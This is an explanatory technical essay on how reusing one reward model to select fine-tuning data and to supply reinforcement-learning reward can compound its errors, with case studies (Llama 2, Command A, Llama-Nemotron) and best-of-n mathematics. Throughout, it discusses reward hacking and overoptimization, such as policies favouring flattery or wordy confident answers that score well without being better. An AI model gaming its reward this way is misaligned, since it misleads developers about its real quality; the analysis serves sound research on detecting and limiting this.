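# Compounding reward model errors when one scorer curates training data and optimizes the policy

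## How one reward model comes to do two jobs

Developers train a chat assistant in two phases. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. During post-training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Most of post-training requires telling good answers from bad ones, and people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer the model writes. So developers build an automatic scorer to judge the answers instead.

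The scorer can choose training examples. The model writes several answers to a question, the scorer rates them, and the developers train the model to imitate the highest-rated one. The scorer can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes an answer, the scorer rates it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some pipelines run both steps in sequence with the same scorer.

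Using one scorer both to choose training examples and to reward the policy may compound the scorer's mistakes. Suppose it overrates long answers. The chosen examples will then run long, the model trained on them will write longer answers, and reinforcement learning will start from that model and reward it for writing longer still. Other mistakes are specific to a single answer and could average out over thousands of examples. How much of the scorer's error accumulates depends on the kind of error and on how strongly each step optimizes the score.

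### Policies, reward models and two ways to use a score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, and any kind of training moves probability from some answers to others.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually start from a language model and swap the part that predicts the next token for a part that outputs a single score. They train it on comparisons: an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the reward model has to learn scores that agree with these choices. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

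$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the one that lost, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open-source training toolkit, gives this loss for this step.

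Since the loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves it unchanged. The comparisons determine how answers to the same prompt rank, but they provide no direct information about whether a poem scored 3 is as good as tax advice scored 3.

A developer can replace a reward model of this sort with a language model that writes out some reasoning and then a verdict (a judge model, or *generative reward model*), or with automatic tests, for instance on code. *Scorer* here means any of these three.

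The cheapest use of a scorer is *best-of-n*: sample $n$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the policy and keep

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{i}\, r(x,y_i).$$

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues tried a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They sampled several summaries of a text from a model that had only supervised training, scored them with a reward model and took the top one. This raises the scores without changing the model's weights, and they called the result "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

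*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* also trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the developer chooses prompts and a reward model, samples answers to each prompt from the current checkpoint (a saved state of the model), ranks them by score, and runs supervised fine-tuning on the top ones. This raises the probability of each token in the chosen answers. A developer can also keep every answer above a score threshold instead of the best one per prompt. But a threshold compares scores across prompts, and Bradley-Terry training does not fix how those scores relate.

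Reinforcement learning uses the same number differently. The policy writes an answer, the scorer rates it, an update makes high-scoring answers more probable, and the next answers come from the updated policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are two common rules for the update. Left alone, the process would drift toward whatever text gets the highest score, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the supervised model from which the run began, and maximize

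$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The *KL divergence* in the second term is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers generated by the policy. It is measured in nats, and is about one nat when the policy's typical answers are about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat. Hu and colleagues say the penalty is meant to limit overoptimization of the reward model.

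The score $r$ is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the developers want, which is useful and safe answers, and nobody can compute it. In experiments, researchers substitute a larger "gold" reward model or an exact check. As training raises a policy's proxy reward, the true reward usually rises for a while too. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, and researchers have fitted curves to this pattern. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy scores higher on new prompts too, but by a flawed metric. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns the proxy reward without doing what the developers wanted. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful,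 and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

When a scorer is used twice, it also matters whether its errors are systematic or idiosyncratic. A *systematic error* is tied to a feature that many answers share, such as length or flattery. The example of ever longer answers involves this kind of error. An *idiosyncratic error* is peculiar to one prompt or answer, as when the reward model overrates one proof for reasons that do not carry over to the next.

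### Llama 2, a pipeline with both steps

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a family of chat models, in enough detail to follow the scorer from one job to the other. The team began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples from annotators. When they carefully reviewed 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as those written by annotators, so they moved their annotation effort to comparing answers. They eventually had about 1.4 million comparisons and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

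The helpfulness reward model was useful but far from exact, agreeing with the annotators on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness pairs. Agreement reached 80.7% where annotators had found one answer significantly better, but was only 54.7%, close to chance, where they had found the difference negligible or were unsure. Annotators also agreed less with each other on close pairs, which explains part of the drop. Still, picking the best of dozens of samples from one model will often mean choosing between close pairs, where the reward model is unreliable.

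The team trained five successive versions with human feedback, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each round, they sampled $K$ answers per prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model they had at the time, and fine-tuned on the top answer. They also plotted the maximum and median scores among up to 100 samples. As the number of samples grew, the median stayed flat while the maximum kept rising, and they read the gap between the two curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. But the gap is measured in the reward model's own scores, so it includes both real differences in quality and chance errors in the scoring, and the plot cannot separate them.

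Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the answers that the scorer chose from. The team then fine-tuned the smaller models on the chosen answers. The scorer's mistakes therefore affected the training of every size of model, including those whose own answers it had not ranked at this step.

Up to the fourth version, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, they ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. The PPO reward combined the two reward models. It used the safety score for prompts the team had tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The team rescaled this combined score and applied a KL penalty, with $\beta=0.01$ for the two smaller models and $0.005$ for the two larger ones. If the rescaling gave the scores a standard deviation of one (the usual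 meaning of "whitening", the team's word for it), then the penalty was light, because at $\beta=0.01$ moving ten nats from the reference policy reduced the reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The team also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop each run early, after 200 to 400 iterations.

Touvron and colleagues do not say whether the reward model that picked the answers also provided the reward that PPO then maximized. The team collected new comparisons every week and kept training better reward models on the accumulated data, in part because a reward model is less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Picking answers and PPO may well have used different checkpoints. Those checkpoints would have shared most of their training data, so an error that came from the data, such as one caused by Meta's annotators preferring some style, would have been present in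 both.

Through RLHF-V3, the team chose each round's training samples only from the previous round's outputs, so V3 learned only from answers that V2 had written. V3 was better overall but worse at composing rhyming lines. The team suspected forgetting, in which a network loses skills that its current training data does not exercise. They added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds back into the pool, and they report that this brought considerable improvement and dealt with the problem, though they give no figures.

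It is tempting to count the rhymes as an example of compounding scorer error, and I don't think the evidence allows it.

The account gives no evidence that the reward models penalized rhymes. A simpler mechanism would be enough to explain the decline. Even with a perfect scorer, a skill that rarely appears among one round's top-scoring samples can become rarer in the next round, and the scorer cannot select what the policy no longer writes.

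The team also checked directly for overoptimization. They cited Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) and scored their models with a more general reward model trained on various open-source preference datasets. If the policy had been exploiting quirks of Meta's own reward models, its score on those should have kept rising while its score on the general one flattened or fell. They saw no such divergence, and guessed that repeatedly updating the models was helping to prevent it.

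This result is somewhat reassuring, but the check can expose only errors on which the two scorers differ. Meta's helpfulness reward model was trained partly on open-source preference datasets, so the two scorers may have shared training data and could easily have shared errors. The guess about the cause is also untested, because the check followed a single pipeline that had updates throughout.

Llama 2's win rate against ChatGPT was lower with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's own reward models, as the team had expected, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time under GPT-4. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. Because the prompt sets differ, the gaps between these win rates do not measure how much the reward models'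 scores were inflated, but they are in the direction one would expect from a policy tuned to its own scorer.

### Why developers use a scorer again

A good scorer is expensive to build, mostly because of the labels, but costs little to run. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere trained the reward model for its Command A model first on about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabelled by an ensemble of other reward models, and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. Even in the smaller set, some of the labels came from ensembles of models rather than people. A company that supplements its human labels this heavily is unlikely to commission a second set to train a separate scorer for one stage of training.

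A team could split its comparisons and train a separate reward model for each stage. The two models would be independent, but each would be less accurate because it was trained on less data. The Llama 2 team found that reward model accuracy was still rising with more comparisons when they stopped collecting them.

Running the reward model takes little compute. In the configuration that Hu and colleagues used for PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, it occupied 4 of 32 GPUs. When they profiled a smaller model, generating the answers took about 80% of the training time. Their toolkit supports both PPO and rejection sampling, so a developer who already has a reward model can use it for either without building anything new.

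A team that believes one reward model is its best measure of quality also has a sensible reason to use it throughout the pipeline, since using a worse one for half of it would look like a mistake. The Llama 2 team's rule of scoring with the best reward model available leads to reuse even if nobody explicitly decides to reuse the model.

### What the recipes of 2025 and 2026 do

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the literature poorly documents how developers select a reward model for rejection sampling and where they place that step in the training sequence, so estimating how common reuse is takes some care. The errors the two stages share also depend on how their scorers are related. If both stages use the same scorer, they share all its errors. Two scorers trained on the same comparisons share the errors that come from the data, but not those that arise by chance in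 a single training run. Unrelated scorers share only the errors that scorers in general tend to make.

Cohere's Command A is the clearest case of the same reward model doing both jobs. *Command A* reports that the company trained a Bradley-Terry reward model to filter data and guide online preference learning, and also used it for evaluation. In the last phase of post-training, called polishing, the developers sampled four answers per prompt, ranked them with this reward model and fine-tuned on the top one. Next they trained on preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They also dropped prompts with a low average reward, along with any pair from their instruction-following, mathematics and code sets in which the reward model scored the supposedly better answer lower. They then ran online reinforcement learning with the same KL-penalized objective as above.

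The prompts for that last step came from a subset of those in the supervised data. A prompt on which the reward model makes an idiosyncratic error could therefore be scored more than once, which makes the error more likely to recur. New answers to the same prompt may not trigger it, though.

Cohere's developers were aware of the risk. They alternated between training on fixed preference pairs and online reinforcement learning, and found that this helped limit hacking of the reward model. They repeated the cycle until human preference ratings stopped improving. Using human ratings to decide when to stop was probably the important choice, because the reward model both selected the data and supplied the reward.

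The other clear case is *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from the chip maker NVIDIA. To create general-purpose training examples, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-R1, another company's model, write several answers to each prompt, then used the Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reward model to choose among them. Later, to improve chat, it trained the policy to maximize the same reward model's score. Two rounds of 500 steps each raised the 49-billion-parameter version's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of conversational quality, from 69.1 to 88.1. Scores on the other benchmarks NVIDIA used also rose, except on one that tests instruction following.

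The two jobs were very unequal in size, however. Chat made up 39,792 of about 33 million synthetic training examples, or 0.12%, while mathematics and code accounted for nearly all the rest. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the candidates, so when the reward model curated data, it selected among a teacher's answers rather than the policy's own. If its errors compounded in Llama-Nemotron, they started from a small effect on the training data.

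A scorer can also optimize a policy first and curate training data afterward. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs and adding them to the model's supervised training data. "Successful" probably meant that a solution earned a high reward in those runs, in which case the reward also selected the demonstrations used in later training.

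Documented cases of two scorers trained on the same data are harder to find. Llama 2 comes close, and so does an earlier phase of training in *Command A*. In that phase, Cohere scored new answers with reward models built on its most recent checkpoints, turned the scores into supervised examples and preference pairs, retrained, and repeated the process. It used its annotators' comparisons to train both the policy and the reward model.

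NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the preference data of an earlier NVIDIA model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The data combines a public set called HelpSteer3, part of a set of human votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also follows the earlier recipe for a generative reward model. This does not show reuse between the stages of either model. But if a developer fine-tuned a new model on answers from one of these models and then used the same preference data for its reward, the same annotators' tastes would influence both stages, even if no single scorer was used twice.

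Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a case of unrelated scorers. The team assembled about 9 million supervised examples from 17 public datasets and used the answers as released rather than generating new ones. In the final stage, reinforcement learning on open-ended quality, a preference judge supplied the reward, and the whole recipe needed no new human annotation. The team put this stage after those with rewards that are hard to game, such as code tests, so that the policy would spend as little time as possible under a reward it could exploit. The final stage raised the score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6 to 53.0.

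Amazon did not choose its examples with the judge from its final stage, but a similar scorer may still have influenced the data before Amazon used it. Other models wrote many of the answers in those public datasets, and any filters the datasets' makers applied also affected which examples were available to Amazon.

JetBrains did not use a learned reward model to optimize the policy in the reinforcement learning of its Mellum2 model. Every prompt in that stage had a programmatic check of correctness instead. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers did not want a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". But tests can also be used both to curate training data and to optimize the policy, and they have errors of their own. Cohere validated much of its supervised code data by running it, and in reinforcement learning it rewarded code by the share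 of unit tests passed.

For several other recent models, only one of the two scorers is known. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a loop much like Llama 2's. After a round of reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward model picks the best for more supervised fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning follows. The extra round raised the average on mathematical benchmarks from 60.37 to 62.24. It is not known whether the reward model that picked the answers also supplied the reward in either round of reinforcement learning.

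NVIDIA's newer models have the same gap. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has a separate final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) NVIDIA published the generative reward model it had used for this kind of training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), a new variant of that reward model trains a specialist "alignment teacher", which the final Super model learns to match on a share of its prompts. The supervised chat examples follow the Ultra recipe, with newer answers from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models, and NVIDIA names no filter for them. It is therefore public which reward model shapes the chat behaviour of these systems, but not which scorer, if any, chose their chat demonstrations.

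## What best-of-n selection does to a reward model's errors

Selection can put a scorer's errors into the training data before any training takes place, so a single round of best-of-n is the place to start. Fix a prompt $x$ and write the score of an answer $y$ as

$$r(x,y)=v(x,y)+e(x,y),$$

where $v$ is the true reward and $e$ is the scorer's error. Keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers raises $r$ by construction. How much of that rise is $v$ and how much is $e$ depends on how the errors are distributed.

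### Why the winner's error is positive

Suppose a policy writes two equally good answers, and the scorer's error on each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The higher-scoring answer has an error of $-1$ only if both answers do, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average error is therefore $0.75-0.25=+0.5$, even though the average error over all answers is zero. With ten such answers, the highest-scoring answer's average error is 0.998.

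The same thing happens when the answers differ in quality. If an answer's true reward and its rivals' scores are held fixed, it wins when its error is above some cutoff, and keeping only the cases above a cutoff can't lower the average error. So if errors average zero at every level of true reward, the winner's error averages more than zero whenever errors sometimes decide who wins. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains it through auctions, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

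So a scorer can be unbiased on the policy's ordinary answers and still be biased on the answers it selects. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt have this effect, because an error shared by all the answers doesn't change which one is selected.

Best-of-n scores each of $n$ answers once and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger $n$ gives more chances to find an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Drawing more answers doesn't average out the reward model's errors. Averaging reduces error when someone measures the same thing repeatedly and the errors are independent, but a reward model is a fixed function, so scoring the same answer again gives the same number with the same error. If the scorer is a judge model that samples its reasoning, averaging several verdicts on one answer removes the randomness in the verdicts, but not the error in the judge's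 average verdict.

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove the inflation in the winners' scores either, because the winner's expected error is positive on each prompt. But the flaws behind those errors can cancel if they differ between prompts. If the scorer overrates one proof for its notation and one poem for its title, the two winners share no flaw, whereas a scorer that overrates long responses will pick long winners on every prompt.

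### A worked case with normal distributions

Suppose an answer's score $s$ is the sum of its true reward $v$ and an error $e$, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, and $v$ and $e$ contribute equally to it. An answer with score $s$ therefore has an expected true reward of $s/2$ and an expected error of $s/2$.

Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for $n=10$, 2.51 for $n=100$ and 3.24 for $n=1{,}000$. The winning score averages $\sqrt2\,m_n$, so true reward and error each rise by $m_n/\sqrt2$ on average. The table also gives two win rates, which measure how often the selected answer beats a single fresh answer from the same policy. Its KL divergence column measures divergence from the policy, as the next subsection explains. The $n=4$ row matches the number of answers Cohere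 sampled per prompt when polishing Command A.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in score | Rise in true reward | Rise in error | Win rate by score | Win rate by true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 80% | 71% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 91% | 80% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 99% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 99.9% | 97% |

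At every $n$, half of the apparent improvement is error. The true reward still rises with $n$, so selecting from 1,000 answers would give better ones than selecting from 10. The winner's curse alone makes the score too high but doesn't make the answers worse. The true reward can fall as $n$ grows only if the errors have some other problem.

When the variances differ, the true reward rises by $\rho\,\sigma_v m_n$, where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $\rho=\sigma_v/\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$ is the correlation between score and true reward. A perfect scorer would give $\sigma_v m_n$, so $\rho$ is the share of the possible gain that selection achieves. In the table, this share is 71%.

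For normal variables, $\rho$ also determines how often the scorer ranks two random answers correctly, which is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The scorer in the table gets 75% of pairs right. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of pairs. If the annotators were always right, that would mean a correlation of 0.40 and an error variance about five times that of the true reward, and best-of-100 would raise the true reward by 1.01 instead of 1.77. The actual correlation was probably higher, because some of the disagreements were annotators' mistakes.

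### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n changes which answers come out, so it defines a new policy, and its KL divergence from the original measures how hard the selection was. Rank all the answers the policy could write by score, and let $u$ between 0 and 1 be an answer's position in that ranking, weighted by probability. A single draw has $u$ spread evenly. The highest of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, which gives

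$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives 1.40, 3.62 and 5.91 nats for 10, 100 and 1,000 answers. It is exact if scores never tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability, so that the same answer never turns up twice.

A real language model can produce the same response twice, and many papers used the KL formula without stating that it assumes this never happens. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time. The KL divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

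Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no answer has a probability above $\delta$. For $n=100$, the error is at most 0.01 nats if no answer is more likely than about one in two million. A policy that writes several paragraphs will usually meet this condition, but one that picks a letter on a multiple-choice test won't.

The formula does not depend on how good the scorer is. Choosing the top-scoring answer from 100 gives a KL divergence of 3.62 nats whether the reward model is excellent or its scores have nothing to do with quality, provided that it always gives the same answer the same score. (Picking one of the 100 at random would give zero, because the result is an ordinary sample from the policy.) KL divergence therefore measures how strongly selection changed the policy's output, but not whether it favored better answers or ones the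 scorer overrated.

The density $nu^{n-1}$ also has a maximum of $n$, so best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was. When $n=100$, a defect found in one answer in 10,000 can appear in at most 1% of the winners. This limit gives some protection against rare errors when $n$ is small, but less as $n$ grows.

### When a few errors are very large

The true reward can fall if the error differs from the one in the worked case. Suppose the true reward is still normal with variance 1 and the scorer is exactly right on 99.9% of answers, but a glitch adds 20 points to the remaining 0.1%, which are chosen without regard to quality. Best-of-n then selects a glitched answer whenever the sample contains one.

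With 10 answers, glitches are rare and the true reward rises by 1.52, nearly as much as with a perfect scorer. With 100, it rises by 2.27. With 1,000, the chance of at least one glitch is 63%, and a lone glitched answer has only average quality, so the expected rise drops to 1.37. With 3,000, it drops to 0.89. The scorer has the same small defect in every case and looks almost perfect on ordinary answers.

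At 10,000 answers, the rise in true reward recovers to 1.50. Each sample contains about ten glitched answers, and because they all get the same 20-point bonus, the scorer ranks them correctly against each other. If some glitches added 20 points, others 200 and a few 2,000, the winner would usually be the answer with the largest bonus, regardless of its quality.

Such errors have a *heavy tail*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$, as with power laws and the lognormal distribution. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. If only one is heavy-tailed, it is nearly always the extreme one.

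Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, $X$ has a slightly strengthened form of heavy tail, and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\,V\mid X+V\ge t\,]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the answers above it approaches the policy's ordinary average. If instead the errors are independent and their tail falls off faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, that average grows without bound.

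The proof covers keeping every answer above a threshold, but the result also holds for best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random answer that scored higher. Best-of-n therefore uses the runner-up's score as its threshold, which rises as $n$ grows.

How fast the winning score grows with $n$ also depends on the tail of the score distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the probability of a score exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as $\exp(-t^\theta)$, up to constants, the expected maximum of $n$ scores grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Normal tails have $\theta=2$, which gives $\sqrt{\log n}$. With $\theta=\tfrac12$ the rate is $(\log n)^2$, so going from 10 answers to 1,000 can multiply the expected maximum by about nine. These bounds apply to the score,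 so if the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, it is the error in the winning score that grows faster.

Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor warning sign. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can reach any average score by giving slightly more probability to answers with enormous scores, even as its KL divergence from the original policy shrinks toward zero. These answers are so overrated that producing them very rarely is enough to raise the average. Best-of-n can't do exactly this, since $n$ fixes how much it reweights answers, but a policy trained on the score can in principle.

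There is little evidence that current reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found only modest gains, from sequences so improbable that the chat model would never have sampled them. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it. A sample of 16,000 also reveals little about errors that occur once in 100,000 answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

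Independence is the weaker assumption. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the scorer makes no mistakes except on middling answers, those with a true reward between $-1$ and 1. There its errors are normal with variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so this looks like a decent scorer. But very high scores nearly always come from middling answers with large errors, because truly excellent answers are much rarer. As the threshold rises, the average true reward above it stays bounded instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the middling answers need the least help from the error.)

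In experiments, the true reward falls under strong optimization even with reward models like these. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the error and the true reward are dependent, because the features that earn undeserved points also make the answers worse. They don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in other reward models.

### When a bad behaviour becomes more common

Splitting the score into true reward and error requires a numerical true reward, which developers don't have. Often they want to know something simpler, such as whether selection will make flattery more common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a condition for this that doesn't require a true reward.

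Let $M(y)=1$ if an answer shows the bad behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let

$$\eta(s)=P\big(M(Y)=1\mid r(x,Y)=s\big)$$

be the rate of the behaviour among answers with score $s$. Sample $n$ answers independently, keep the one with the highest score, and break ties at random. If $\eta$ never decreases as $s$ rises, the selected answer $Y^*$ satisfies

$$P\big(M(Y^*)=1\big)\ \ge\ P\big(M(Y)=1\big),$$

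and the left side never decreases as $n$ grows. If $\eta$ never increases, both statements reverse, and selection makes the behaviour rarer or leaves its rate alone.

The proof has two steps. First, selection shifts the distribution of scores upward. If $S$ is the score of one answer, the highest of $n$ scores is at most $t$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $P(S\le t)^n$, and this is no larger than $P(S\le t)$. Second, once the winning score is known, the losing answers give no further information about the winner, so the winner's chance of showing the behaviour is $\eta$ at that score. Since $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, moving probability toward higher scores cannot lower its average. The inequality is strict if $\eta$ rises over part of the range that scores cover.

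Suppose 20% of a policy's answers flatter the user, and flattery adds one point to a score that is otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The share of flattering answers, $\eta$, then rises with the score. Best-of-10 selects a flattering answer about 50% of the time, and best-of-100 about 74%, even though this systematic error would be hard to notice in any single comparison. An idiosyncratic error isn't tied to any particular behaviour, so $\eta$ stays flat across scores for any behaviour a developer might measure.

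The condition concerns the net association between score and behaviour, whatever the cause. Suppose flattering answers also tend to be careless, and the scorer penalizes carelessness more than it rewards flattery. Then higher-scoring answers are less flattering on average, and selection reduces flattery even though the scorer rewards it.

Africa and Mani propose a diagnostic in which a developer estimates $\eta$ by sampling answers, scoring them and checking each for the behaviour. If the estimated rate is flat across scores, selection should barely change it, so a large change in a model trained on the selected answers must have come from something else. They apply this test in their own experiments.

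The proposition does not cover cases where $\eta$ falls over part of the range and rises elsewhere, as in the glitch example. There, poor answers become rarer as the score rises through the ordinary range, but are common again among the few answers with 20 undeserved points. An estimate of $\eta$ from a few hundred answers would show only the falling part, and a developer relying on it would wrongly expect best-of-1,000 to be safer than best-of-100.

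### When best-of-n is optimal and when it degrades

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true reward under best-of-n either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as $n$ grows. This is too general, because the true reward in the glitch example changes direction twice, and capping it at plus or minus 5 would make it bounded while barely changing the figures. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward, as a function of the score, changes direction at most once. That is a reasonable guess for many scorers, but nobody can check it far out in the tail without sampling there.

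Other results compare best-of-n with the best that any method could do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the policy's own answers. They compare the selected answer with one from some better policy $\pi^*$, and measure how well the original policy covers the answers of $\pi^*$ by a number $C$, which is large if $\pi^*$ favours answers that the original rarely writes. With rewards between 0 and $R$, and $n$ large enough relative to $C$, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

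$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as likely. If the scorer's errors fall on exactly the answers that selection favours, an average error of $\varepsilon$ can become $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss is this large, up to logarithmic factors.

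Choosing $n$ to balance the two terms leaves a shortfall that scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the shortfalls are about 0.05 and 0.01. A more cautious selection rule reaches the better rate, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows.

Best-of-n matches the best possible rate when no answer is much more likely under $\pi^*$ than under the original policy. Tasks with right and wrong answers are the main example. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, making each correct answer ten times as likely produces a policy that always solves it, so best-of-n needs only a few dozen samples.

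Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 8,192 answers per problem from Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model. Compared with a single unselected answer, accuracy was 5.6% lower when a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose the answer and 13.1% higher when a 7-billion-parameter one did. The KL formula gives the same upper bound of 8.0 nats in both cases, so the difference came from the reward models and not from the strength of selection.

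Best-of-n fares better when judged by win rate instead of expected reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study win rate because they argue that expected reward means little when all the data are comparisons. They measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, roughly the share of random pairs that it ranks wrongly. In win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

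The two results are compatible because a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one each count as one loss in a win rate. Sriraman and Block's result is somewhat reassuring for a developer who mostly wants users to prefer the new answers, but a developer worried about rare, very harmful answers should give more weight to the result on expected reward.

The win rate of best-of-n can still degrade if $n$ is too large. The bound on the shortfall contains a term of order $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$, which grows in proportion to $n$. This bound covers the worst case and is often very pessimistic. For the scorer in the normal case, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 0.25, and the term passes 1 at $n=3$ if the unstated constant is about 1. Since no win rate can fall short by more than 1, the bound is then uninformative, while the actual win rate climbs to 97% at $n=1{,}000$.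 Two scorers with the same pairwise accuracy can behave quite differently under selection, depending on whether their mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated at the top.

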